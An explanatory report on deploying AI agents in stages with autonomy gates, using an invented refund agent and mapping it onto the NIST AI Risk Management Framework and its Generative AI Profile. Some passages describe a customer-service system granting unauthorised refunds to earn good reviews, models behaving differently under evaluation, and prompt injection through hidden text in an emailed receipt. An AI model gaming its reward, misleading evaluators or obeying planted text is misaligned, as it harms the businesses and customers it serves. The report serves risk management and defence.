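# Staged Deployment of AI Agents: Autonomy Gates and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

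## What does it mean to scale AI agents in stages?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions through software tools over several steps to reach a goal. Businesses and governments use agents to write code, handle IT requests and deal with customers. Scaling an agent in stages means starting it on a narrow job under close supervision, gathering evidence of how well it does that job, and widening what it may do only once the evidence is good enough for the next step.

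A chatbot produces text and leaves any action to a person. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a refund, it explains the returns policy. An agent with access to the shop's systems can look up the order, compare the purchase date with the policy and send the money. It works in a loop: the model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom make the same distinction between generative AI, which makes content for people to use or act on, and agents, which take actions themselves.

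The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features of AI agents because there is no consensus on a definition. Most agents inside companies are hybrids that follow fixed rules for some steps and use the model's judgement for others.

An agent usually involves several organisations. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts the system to use, and the user works with it or talks to it. IMDA adds platform providers, tool providers and application builders, and one company can fill several of these roles. A retailer that buys a customer-service agent from a software vendor is the deployer, and its users are the staff who check the agent's work and the customers who write to it. IMDA holds that deployers and the people who oversee agents stay accountable for what the agents do. The retailer is therefore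 responsible for deciding whether to widen the agent's powers, even though it may know very little about the underlying model.

### What an agent can do and what it may decide

An agent's action-space is the set of actions it can take, given its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it decides and acts without human instruction or approval. A deployer can change either one without changing the other, though people often conflate them.

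IMDA illustrates this with a software engineering agent. An agent that can list the files in a directory but must ask before opening one has a small action-space and little autonomy. If it can freely search and read files to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything, it has more autonomy over a small action-space. An agent that can browse the web and modify files, but needs a person's approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. An agent that browses, writes code, tests it and releases it to customers on its own has a large action-space and a high level of autonomy.

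Counting tools is a poor way to measure action-space. A "computer use" agent may have a single tool that controls a computer and its browser, yet it can do nearly anything a person can do by clicking and typing.

A bad decision by the model cannot damage a database that the agent has no permission to write to, but if the agent has permission and must ask first, safety depends on somebody reading the request properly. IMDA therefore prefers access controls that block a tool to written instructions telling the agent not to use it.

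### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose a retailer that receives 2,000 refund requests a day wants an AI agent to process refunds. Of these requests, 1,800 are for less than $100, and those average $40. Similar agents are on sale. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers new ones in Amazon's customer service software. The retailer plans to deploy its agent in four stages.

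| Stage | What the agent does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and the order, drafts a decision | Decide every case and make the payment |
| 2 | Pays a refund after approval | Approve or reject every refund |
| 3 | Pays refunds of up to $100 alone | Approve larger refunds, monitor the small ones |
| 4 | Pays refunds of up to $500 alone | Approve refunds above $500, monitor the rest |

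A stage is a period of deployment with a fixed action space, autonomy, volume and form of oversight. A gate between two stages is a decision point with criteria written in advance and a named person who decides. Writing the criteria in advance matters because a team that has spent half a year on an agent and finds it right 96 times in 100 will otherwise be tempted to set the target at 96.

At Stage 2, the retailer has a human in the loop, meaning a person reviews and approves each action before it takes effect. At Stage 3, the small refunds have a human on the loop, meaning a person actively monitors them and has the authority and practical means to intervene. Being able to intervene is the demanding part. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, the agent handles a small refund every 48 seconds, too fast for anyone to study each one. The monitor has to work from totals, samples and alarms,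 and needs a working switch to stop payments.

The retailer wants Stage 3 because it cuts approvals from 2,000 a day to about 200. It should hesitate because up to $72,000 a day (1,800 times $40) could then leave the company without anyone approving it beforehand. Stage 4 would free at most another 200 requests a day from approval, a tenth of the total. But each of those can be worth up to $500, so Stage 4 could add as much as $100,000 a day to the sum at risk, more than doubling it.

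### Four ways a deployment grows

Moving from Stage 1 to Stage 2 gives the agent a new tool, the payment system. Stages 3 and 4 add no tools but reduce the approval the agent needs. These are the two kinds of growth that deployers tend to notice, because someone has to change a setting for each.

Volume can grow without any change of setting. Suppose the agent wrongly pays one small refund in every hundred. At 1,800 refunds a day, that is 18 bad payments, or about $720. If the holiday season doubles the number of requests, the same agent with the same permissions and error rate loses twice as much, and the staff who monitor it have half as much time per case. IMDA lists speed and volume as a risk because an agent can do harm faster than overseers can detect and stop it.

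The fourth kind of growth is in the number of agents. In IMDA's example, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent may do its job correctly, yet the customer is promised a refund and then refused it. Agents can also pass errors to one another. The possible outcomes multiply as agents are added, and testing each agent separately cannot reveal how the group will behave.

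An agent's role can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Its owner reviews those permissions only at launch, and other agents come to rely on its outputs over time. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow inherits the agent's permissions and can approve payments without setting off alerts. The agent was less dangerous at launch because nothing else depended on it yet. A gate that covers only planned expansions would miss this growth, so the definition of a stage should include volume and connections to other agents as well as tools and approvals.

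### Why organisations stage the growth

One reason is that some actions cannot be undone. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but IMDA counts payments as irreversible, along with permanently deleting data and sending messages, and recommends human approval before such actions. A retailer can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but it cannot reverse the payment itself. If a person has to approve each refund, they can catch the mistake before the money is sent. Once the agent pays without approval, the retailer learns of the mistake afterwards and has to recover the money or write it off. A cap on the amount, such as the $100 cap in Stage 3, limits the loss from each payment but not the number of payments.

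The other reason is that testing before launch cannot reveal every failure. IMDA attributes this to the agent's freedom of action and its changing environment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, identical prompts can lead to different actions, and a model may behave differently while it is being evaluated, so test results may not predict its behaviour in use. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a summary of a CNBC report, describes a customer-service system that granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews. The account is second-hand and short on detail, but a test of single cases could easily miss such a failure, because one generous refund looks like good service and the pattern emerges only over many customers.

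The six agencies therefore recommend deploying agents in phases, gradually increasing their access and autonomy, and evaluating them continuously to decide when to expand and when to roll back. IMDA likewise advises a gradual rollout, which a deployer can control by setting who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can access.

IMDA reports that Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, is introducing coding agents in stages. In October 2025, after testing for known failures and attacks, GovTech gave its own developers two coding agents. It kept the agents away from critical systems and from outside tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to other software. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and had testers attack its safeguards. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case in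 mid-2026, extends the agents to developers in other government agencies and then to outside contractors, and adds approved external tools a few at a time. It also lets agents run some commands in a sealed-off environment without asking for approval, because constant requests were wearing down the human approvers. IMDA describes what GovTech learned between the phases but doesn't give the criteria for starting the second, so the case is better evidence that staging is practical than that the timing was right.

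A small first stage exposes common failures but tends to miss rare ones. For example, a fault that occurs once in 50,000 refunds will probably not appear in a week of 14,000. An attacker may also ignore an agent that can pay $100 but target it once it can pay $500. In that case, a clean record at one stage is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

Official advice differs in tone on how far the steps should lead. The six agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a later edition of the same guidance, keeps that sentence. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. IMDA, by contrast, includes the example of a company whose agent runs the monthly payroll within a spending limit that a human director sets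 for each cycle and hardware enforces. The refund agent might never leave Stage 2 under the agencies' stricter advice, whereas under IMDA's that depends on whether the retailer can limit the risk and tolerate what remains.

### Frameworks, standards, laws and a change of vocabulary

Documents about AI risk differ greatly in how binding they are. A voluntary framework is advice, which an organisation may follow in full, in part or not at all. IMDA's framework and the six agencies' guidance are both advice. A certifiable standard, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations manage AI, sets requirements that an outside auditor can check before issuing a certificate. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a court or regulator can penalise a breach. A voluntary framework can also become binding on a supplier if a large customer writes it into a contract.

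The best-known American document on managing AI risk, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in January 2023. NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, tests, guidelines and standards, but it does not police the companies that use them.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Readers will therefore meet the new term in the current versions of such documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so the term covers the same systems as before, but in the technology industry superintelligence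 usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Under the order, the invented refund agent would count as super intelligence, and so would far simpler software that makes predictions or recommendations.

Statutes still use "AI", and nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language on a federal definition, so the meaning could still change. Usage is mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on a single State Department page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". NIST retitled its topic page *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017) the day after the order, but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

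## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask of deployers?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a guide for organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. A deployer that follows it decides how much risk to accept, tests the system in conditions like those of real use, uses the results to decide whether to go ahead, and keeps a way to switch the system off. NIST does not say how much risk is acceptable or how much an AI system may do alone.

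### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It also publishes the Playbook, an online companion with suggestions for each part of the framework. The Playbook's *Govern* page gives the usual formula, in which risk is roughly impact multiplied by likelihood.

The invented refund agent's 18 wrong payments a day cause an expected daily loss of $720. Suppose instead that the agent makes no ordinary mistakes, but on one day in a hundred an attacker tricks it into paying out $72,000. The expected loss is still $720 a day, but the retailer needs different defences. Regular checks on a sample of refunds would find the small mistakes, while the attack calls for an automatic stop. Because a single score hides that difference, it helps to follow another NIST Playbook page, *Measure*, which recommends looking beyond averages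 to pockets of failure where the costs could be high.

NIST counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment as well as harm to the deployer. If the agent refuses a valid $40 refund, the customer loses $40 that the retailer keeps, so a retailer that counts only its own losses will understate the risk.

NIST warns that risk measured in a laboratory may differ from risk in real use, and that a supplier may measure risk differently from its customer or not disclose its method. A system that replaces human work also needs a human baseline. If the retailer has never checked how often its staff pay refunds they should refuse, it cannot tell whether an agent that makes this mistake once in a hundred cases does better or worse than they do.

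NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest. A valid refund agent applies the returns policy correctly, and a reliable one keeps doing so through the holiday rush. The international standard that NIST cites for safety covers property as well as life, health and the environment. A secure agent resists customers who try to trick it into paying, and a resilient system recovers well if the trick works. The retailer should also be able to find out what the agent did, how it reached a decision and why. It has to protect customers' order histories and should check whether the agent refuses some groups of customers more often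 than others without good reason.

These aims can conflict. NIST gives the example of a more accurate system that is harder to interpret, and says that measuring such a trade-off doesn't determine how to resolve it. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and their thresholds to human judgement.

### Four functions and 72 subcategories

The practical part of the framework, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions. Each function contains categories, and each category contains numbered subcategories.

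| Function | Subjects of its categories | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies; accountability; workforce diversity and human roles; risk culture; outside feedback; third parties | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Context; type of system; capabilities, benefits and costs; components; impacts | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Methods and metrics; evaluation of trustworthiness; tracking of risks; feedback on the measurements | 4 | 22 |
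| Manage | Response to risks; strategies for benefit and harm; third parties; monitoring and recovery | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies across the whole organisation, while a deployer can carry out the other three functions for one system at a time. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, then start on Map and continue to Measure or Manage, but it doesn't require that order. An organisation may also choose only some of the subcategories. NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety".

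NIST words each subcategory as an outcome. For example, MAP 1.5 reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A deployer has to choose the document or action that would achieve each outcome.

### Tolerance, scope and responsibility

Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Two subcategories deal with it directly. Under GOVERN 1.3, an organisation has a process for deciding how much risk management a system needs, given that tolerance. The retailer could satisfy this with a company-wide policy that rates every AI system on one scale and sets the testing and oversight required at each level. NIST mentions a simple red-amber-green scale as an option.

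MAP 1.5 calls for a documented risk tolerance. For the refund agent, this could be a dated statement, signed by an executive, that wrong payments may cost at most $900 a day on average, with a separate limit on valid requests wrongly refused. For this subcategory, the Playbook, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, advises setting a maximum risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system. It also suggests considering a "no-go" decision if the risks are too difficult to map. Decision-makers may listen to stakeholders but should decide independently of the stakeholders' financial and reputational interests.

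A risk tolerance means little unless the system's job is defined. Under MAP 1.1, a deployer records the system's intended purpose, setting and likely users, and under MAP 3.3 it specifies the scope of use. NIST's *Map* begins its advice by warning that highly accurate systems can still cause harm. The retailer could write one page listing the agent's tools, payment limit, expected volume and connections to other agents. Airia's *Working Checklists for the NIST AI RMF*, a software vendor's guide, recommends a scope narrow enough that "scope creep" can be detected. If the retailer's page sets a $100 limit, for example, a $120 payment made without approval is clearly a breach.

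The framework asks deployers to make particular people responsible for AI risk. GOVERN 2.1 covers documented roles and lines of communication, and GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. A list of each person's duties would meet GOVERN 2.1, and an executive's signature on each decision would help show that GOVERN 2.3 is met. NIST suggests managing testing separately from development, partly to counter groupthink and the sunk-cost fallacy, the temptation to continue something because of what one has already spent on it. At the retailer, the team that chose and configured the agent should not grade its test.

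GOVERN 3.2 covers what NIST calls human-AI configurations, the ways of dividing work between people and a system. NIST describes a range from fully manual to fully autonomous. A system can offer a person an additional opinion, hand a decision to an expert, or decide by itself. At Stage 1, the refund agent offers an additional opinion by drafting decisions for staff. At Stage 3, it decides small refunds itself and passes larger ones to a person. The retailer could meet GOVERN 3.2 with a table that shows, for each stage, who uses the agent's output, who oversees the agent, and what training each of them needs.

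Under MAP 3.5, the deployer must define, assess and document a procedure for human oversight based on those roles. myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.5* gives the Playbook's reasoning, which is that computer systems have moved from supporting a human operator's decisions towards making decisions with limited human input. For Stage 3, the procedure would state which totals and samples the monitor checks, what triggers an alarm and who may stop payments. To assess it, the retailer could run a drill and time how long the monitor takes to notice a fault and stop the agent.

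### Suppliers

A retailer that buys its agent depends on a vendor, and the vendor may depend on another company for the model. NIST warns that a supplier's technology may be opaque and its risk tolerance different from the deployer's. GOVERN 6.1 therefore covers policies on third-party risk, including infringement of other people's rights, and GOVERN 6.2 covers contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or systems. NIST suggests policies that require thorough testing of purchased systems, clear instructions for their use, and information about their training data and limitations. The retailer could include these requirements in its procurement policy and vendor contracts. For the contingency plan, it needs enough trained staff to process urgent refunds by hand while the agent is down.

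Under MANAGE 3.1, a subcategory of the framework's Manage function, a deployer regularly monitors third-party resources and applies controls to them. MANAGE 3.2 extends the monitoring to pre-trained models, which a developer adapts after someone else has trained them on large amounts of data. In *Manage*, the Playbook page on that function, NIST advises deployers to apply their own risk tolerance to systems they buy and to watch for warning signs such as sparse documentation and inconsistent release schedules.

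The retailer could keep a record of which model version the agent uses and require the vendor to announce changes. If the vendor replaces the model after the retailer has tested it, the test results describe a different system. The retailer then no longer knows the error rate, even if the payment limit and the tools are the same.

### Tests in realistic conditions

MEASURE 2.3 covers performance tests in conditions similar to deployment. NIST recommends measuring false positives and false negatives against the true answer, testing in less than ideal conditions, and recording how the test setting differs from the real one. For the refund agent, a false positive is a payment that the policy forbids, and a false negative is the refusal of a valid request. A test report would be suitable documentation if it gave both rates, described the sample of cases and identified who decided which answers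 were correct.

One realistic test is shadow mode, in which the agent runs on real cases while the retailer records its decisions without carrying them out. However, nobody can profit from deceiving an agent that cannot pay, so shadow mode shows little about how dishonest customers will behave once the agent can. Stage 2 has a similar gap because payments still go through a person. NIST's advice to document such differences matters most at a gate, where the deployer uses evidence from one set of conditions to approve the agent for another.

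Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. Under MEASURE 2.5, deployers demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable and document where its results may not generalise. NIST also asks for measures of uncertainty. If the agent wrongly pays 1% of the refunds in a sample, its true error rate could be higher, and the deployer should report by how much.

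Under MEASURE 2.6, the deployer compares its test results with its risk tolerance. To satisfy it, the deployer has to show that the system is safe, that the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards are applied) does not exceed the tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly outside the limits of its knowledge. The retailer would compare the expected cost of wrong payments, after any checks and caps, with its $900 limit. To test safe failure, it could disconnect the order database and see whether the agent passes the case to staff or pays without the missing information.

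NIST suggests stress tests, simulations before production testing, and tests under conditions like those of past incidents. Its guidance on this subcategory refers mostly to settings such as transport and manufacturing, where failures can injure people. Deployers can also compare residual risk with tolerance for financial losses, although a $900 loss and an injury call for different limits.

### The decision, the switch and the watch afterwards

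MANAGE 1.1, the subcategory closest to a gate, calls for determining whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. A system can have acceptable risk and still not achieve its purpose. The retailer wants Stage 3 to save staff time, so if staff spend the saved hours investigating alarms, the agent has missed its objective even if it makes few mistakes.

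Under MANAGE 2.1, deployers making this decision also consider the resources that risk management requires and viable alternatives that don't use AI. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), draws the same advice from the Playbook. It recommends moving to a non-AI solution if that solution remains more trustworthy after the deployer has resolved conflicts in the system's design. For example, a fixed rule that refunds any unopened item scanned at the warehouse might handle many small refunds without a language model. A decision memo that compares the agent with such a rule and records the reasons for the choice would cover both subcategories.

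MANAGE 2.4 calls for a mechanism to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people to know who is responsible for using it. NIST suggests setting incident thresholds that trigger a shutdown, keeping a backup system, investigating the root cause, and setting criteria for putting a repaired component back into service. The retailer would need a written shutdown procedure, a switch that removes the agent's access to the payment system, and a rehearsal to show that both work.

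MANAGE 4.1 requires the organisation to carry out its plan for monitoring the system after launch, not just write it. The plan includes user feedback, appeals, overrides, incident response, recovery and change management. Under MEASURE 2.4, the deployer also monitors how the system and its components behave in production. NIST advises comparing live results with the earlier tests and setting alerts for when they diverge. The retailer could check a random sample of paid refunds each day, review every successful customer appeal and compare both with its test report.

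### Putting the pieces together

These subcategories supply nearly everything needed for the gate between Stage 2 and Stage 3. After that gate, the agent would pay small refunds on its own. The example and all its figures are invented.

| Part of the gate | Source in the AI RMF | What the retailer brings |
|---|---|---|
| Decider and independent testers | GOVERN 2.1, 2.3 | A named executive and a separate test team |
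| Scope | MAP 3.3 | 1,800 small refunds a day, up to $100 each |
| Tolerance | MAP 1.5 | Wrong payments cost at most $900 a day on average |
| Oversight | GOVERN 3.2, MAP 3.5 | Trained monitors and a procedure for them |
| Performance | MEASURE 2.3 | 1% of small refunds wrongly paid in realistic tests |
| Residual risk | MEASURE 2.6 | An expected $720 a day, against the $900 limit |
| Supplier | GOVERN 6.2, MANAGE 3.1 | A fixed model version and a manual fallback |
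| Shutdown | MANAGE 2.4 | An automatic stop if an hour's refunds exceed $6,000 |
| Monitoring | MANAGE 4.1 | Daily samples and a review of appeals |
| Decision | MANAGE 1.1 | A signed memo with reasons |

The Govern function supplies the people and rules, Map supplies the job and the limit, and Measure supplies most of the evidence. Manage supplies the plans for handling problems and also includes the executive's decision.

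At $40 each, the $900 daily tolerance covers 22.5 wrong refunds, so the agent passes if it gets no more than 1.25% of the 1,800 small refunds wrong. Its error rate is 1%. But if the holidays double the number of small refunds to 3,600, the same error rate would cost $1,440 a day. The agent stays within $900 only up to 2,250 small refunds a day, so the executive could approve Stage 3 on condition that staff resume approving any refunds above that number. NIST provides for this by suggesting policies for approval, conditional approval and disapproval.

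The hourly stop guards against rare attacks that don't show up in the average. Small refunds normally total about $3,000 an hour if requests arrive evenly, so the $6,000 limit is twice that. An attacker could stay below the limit by spreading requests over time, which is one reason to keep the daily samples.

Using these subcategories at every step is an adaptation of the framework. NIST describes an initial go/no-go decision after Map, when the organisation knows enough about the context to decide whether to design, develop or deploy a system at all. MANAGE 1.1 adds a later decision based on fuller evidence. Neither is specifically a decision to widen the powers of a system already in use. The closest match is a question NIST lists under MANAGE 2.4, about how an organisation used its evaluations to determine whether a system can be "scaled up, continue, or be decommissioned". However, NIST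 wants users to repeat the functions throughout a system's life, so a deployer that returns to them at each gate follows the framework's method.

NIST's profiles also suit staged deployment. A Current Profile describes how an organisation manages AI risk now, and a Target Profile describes the outcomes it wants. The retailer could write a Current Profile for Stage 2 and a Target Profile for Stage 3. If the Stage 2 profile lists no working shutdown switch and the Stage 3 profile requires one, the retailer knows to build it before the gate.

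### What NIST leaves to the deployer

The retailer chose the $900 limit itself. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and those words were still in its online text in August 2026. The framework sets no maximum error rate for a system and no minimum number of test cases. It describes a range from fully manual to fully autonomous, but it doesn't divide that range into numbered levels or specify the evidence needed at any point.

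The framework doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance because acceptable risk depends heavily on the context and the use, and changes as systems, policies and norms change. NIST asks organisations to follow any limits already set by laws or industry rules, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. A fixed error rate would make little sense across everything the framework covers, since one wrong decision in a hundred might be tolerable for small refunds but disastrous for drug doses.

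One objection to this freedom is that an organisation can set a gate it will always pass. Suppose tests showed that the refund agent wrongly paid 3% of small refunds, costing the retailer $2,160 a day. The retailer could set its tolerance at $2,500 a day, document it and proceed. On paper, it would have satisfied MAP 1.5 and the part of MEASURE 2.6 that compares residual risk with tolerance.

The same thing can happen earlier, when an organisation classifies its systems. In its practical advice, Airia describes companies that rate every internal tool "low risk" because that is the easiest box to tick on the form, but it gives no figures for how common this is. The rating matters because MANAGE 1.3 calls for planned responses to the risks an organisation deems high priority. In comments on the second draft, UC Berkeley recommended that NIST widen this subcategory from the "most significant"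 risks to all "identified" ones. Under the final wording, the organisation still decides which risks qualify.

The framework contains some checks on how a company sets its risk tolerance. Documenting the tolerance lets an auditor or a new executive see when the company set the figure and who agreed to it. Independent assessors can object to a figure chosen for the company's convenience. NIST also says that where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

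The checks are weaker than they look, though. MEASURE 1.3 lets an organisation use only its own staff as assessors, provided they were not front-line developers. Outside experts and affected communities are consulted "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk can justify less outside scrutiny. The framework is also voluntary, so a company can leave out subcategories that would make it look bad.

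The complaint is right about the text, but that doesn't mean NIST should have picked a number. A deployer can remove much of the problem by setting its risk tolerance before it sees any test results and by giving the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. NIST's advice supports the second step more clearly than the first, since nothing in MAP 1.5 requires deployers to set the tolerance before testing.

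### The revision under way

NIST planned from the start to update the framework and expected a formal review by 2028. But in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* page. In June 2026, NIST still described version 1.0 as "being revised" on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. At the end of August, it still said it would update the Playbook after revising the framework.

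It is unconfirmed whether NIST published a new version between September and December 2026, so a deployer should check NIST's site before relying on the old numbering. *NIST AI RMF*, an online guide by devfloor9, already refers to a version 1.1. Under NIST's numbering system, 1.1 would be a minor revision and 2.0 a major one. None of the NIST pages from June to August lists either version.

The ordered deletions would affect the gate less than they might seem to. The running text of version 1.0 doesn't mention misinformation or climate change by name, although MEASURE 2.12 covers environmental impact. But diversity is the subject of the whole GOVERN 3 category, which also contains GOVERN 3.2 on human roles and oversight. If NIST removes or rewrites that category, GOVERN 3.2 may move or get a new number, so a company that cites the framework in its policies would benefit from quoting the intended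 outcome as well as its number.

NIST can also add detail without changing the framework by publishing a profile that applies it to one technology, sector or use. It published one for generative AI in July 2024. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note proposing a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. NIST intends the profile to guide infrastructure operators on specific risk management practices, but they do not have it yet.

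## How does NIST's generative AI profile apply to agents?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images, code and other content. Most agents run on a language model, so the profile's advice on false output, attacks and suppliers also applies to them. It offers far less on the risks that arise once a system can act, and none of its suggested actions covers an agent's permissions, delegation between agents or irreversible actions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published a profile for agents in February 2026 that covers all three. NIST appears not to have issued its own by early December.

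### Twelve risks and 212 suggested actions

The profile starts with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content stated with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, or output that is too uniform
- human-AI configuration, which covers the ways people misjudge or over-trust a system
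- information integrity, including disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with other companies' models, data and software

The rest of the profile consists mostly of tables of suggested actions. Each action's number ties it to a subcategory of the AI RMF, so GV-1.3-002 is the second action under GOVERN 1.3. NIST also tags every action with the risks it addresses, so a deployer can filter the actions by risk. The retailer in the invented example has little use for the actions on weapons, but those tagged "Information Security" apply directly because its refund agent will handle money and read messages from strangers.

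The profile lists 212 actions under 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. These actions add to the framework and the Playbook, which still apply. Many of them suit developers better than deployers.

Two actions under GOVERN 1.3 come closest to describing a gate. The first, GV-1.3-002, is to "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them as part of the go/no-go process for approving deployment. The second, GV-1.3-007, is to "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

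The retailer's minimum thresholds would be the 1.25% ceiling on wrongly paid refunds, which follows from its $900 daily tolerance, and a ceiling on valid requests refused. The halt plan would name the person who stops the agent and explain how staff process refunds while it is stopped. NIST supplies no figures in either the profile or the framework. The retailer could keep its criteria fixed in advance by letting each review change the thresholds only for later gates.

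A few other actions support the decision. Under MS-2.3-003, testers share their results with the people who have authority to approve a release. Under MG-2.4-004, the organisation sets specific criteria for deactivating a system and reviews them regularly. Under MG-2.4-002, staff escalate incidents that meet those criteria to the organisation's risk management authority. Escalation alone is slow for an agent. If the risk authority takes an hour to answer at Stage 3, the refund agent pays out about another $3,000 in the meantime, so the automatic stop has to come before the escalation.

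The way NIST developed the profile explains much of what is missing. NIST wrote it with a public working group that concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance, which means records of where content came from and who changed it. Even the action on human overrides, MS-4.2-004, has organisations record when people override the system and then check whether the overrides relate to content provenance. NIST also limited the profile to risks that already had evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It said that later revisions would add subcategories, risks and actions.

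The profile has no actions for five of the thirteen subcategories the retailer used to build its Stage 3 gate: GOVERN 2.3 on executive responsibility, MAP 1.5 on risk tolerance, MAP 3.3 on scope, MAP 3.5 on human oversight and MANAGE 1.1 on whether to proceed. A deployer who plans a gate using only the profile will miss these five.

### Five risks that change when a model can act

The table compares failures of a shop's chatbot with failures of the refund agent. All the examples are invented.

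| Risk | Chatbot failure | Agent failure | Do the suggested actions cover the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Tells a customer that a 30-day returns window lasts 60 days | Cites a warehouse scan that doesn't exist and pays $40 | Partly |
| Human-AI configuration | A customer trusts its answer over the written policy | Staff approve its refunds without reading them | Partly, and hardly at all once it pays alone |
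| Information security | A customer tricks it into an offensive reply | Hidden text in an emailed receipt makes it pay a fraudster | Yes for testing, no for limiting the damage |
| Data privacy | Repeats personal details from its training data | Sends one customer's order history to another | Partly |
| Value chain and component integration | Gives bad answers because the vendor used faulty data | Pays too early because an add-on now marks unscanned parcels as returned | Mostly, if people choose its tools |

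**Confabulation.** NIST describes confabulation as harmful when a user believes false content and acts on it. A customer who is wrongly told that the returns window lasts 60 days still has to send the item back, and staff may notice the date. The refund agent, however, uses its own false statement about the scan as the input for its next step, the payment, so the error can cause harm without anyone believing it.

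The profile's checks still work if the deployer applies them to actions. Under MP-2.3-001, testers compare output with known correct answers, so for the refund agent they would compare its payments with what the policy allowed. MS-2.5-003 calls for checking the sources a system cites, both before deployment and in use. The refund agent's sources are order records and scans, so ordinary software can confirm that the scan exists before releasing the money.

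NIST adds that a model may invent the reasoning that supports its answer. At Stage 2, an employee reads the agent's explanation before approving or rejecting its proposed action. A fluent explanation of a wrong refund is worse than no explanation because it may persuade the employee to approve the refund, so the approval screen should show the original records beside the agent's summary.

**Human-AI configuration.** NIST warns that people may over-rely on generative AI as it becomes more reliable, a tendency called automation bias. This is a concern for staged deployment because the agent's good record at Stage 2 may make staff less careful.

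The profile's action MP-3.4-005 calls for continual tracking of how people and the system perform together, and MP-3.4-004 calls for testing human skill separately from the system. Separate tests can change whether an agent passes a gate. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 3% of the 1,800 small refunds, or 54 a day, and staff catch 36 of them. The retailer then sees 18 wrong payments a day, a 1% error rate, and an expected daily loss of $720, which is within its tolerance. At Stage 3, staff no longer check each refund, so all 54 go through and the loss rises to $2,160. The retailer could have foreseen this increase by counting the 36 daily overrides.

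The advice on human-AI configuration stops applying to employees at Stage 3, when the agent pays on its own. NIST defines this risk in terms of poor interactions between a person and a system, and no employee interacts with the agent before it pays. Customers still do, and GV-3.2-004, which covers user feedback and recourse, would give them a way to complain if the agent refuses their request.

**Information security.** In prompt injection, an attacker feeds a system text that it treats as instructions, either by typing it directly or by planting it in a document or web page that the system is likely to read. NIST reported in 2024 that security researchers had already used planted text to steal data and run malicious code. The profile's actions include regular tests for ways around the safeguards (MS-2.6-007) and red-teaming, in which testers try attacks on the system, including prompt injection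 (MS-2.7-007).

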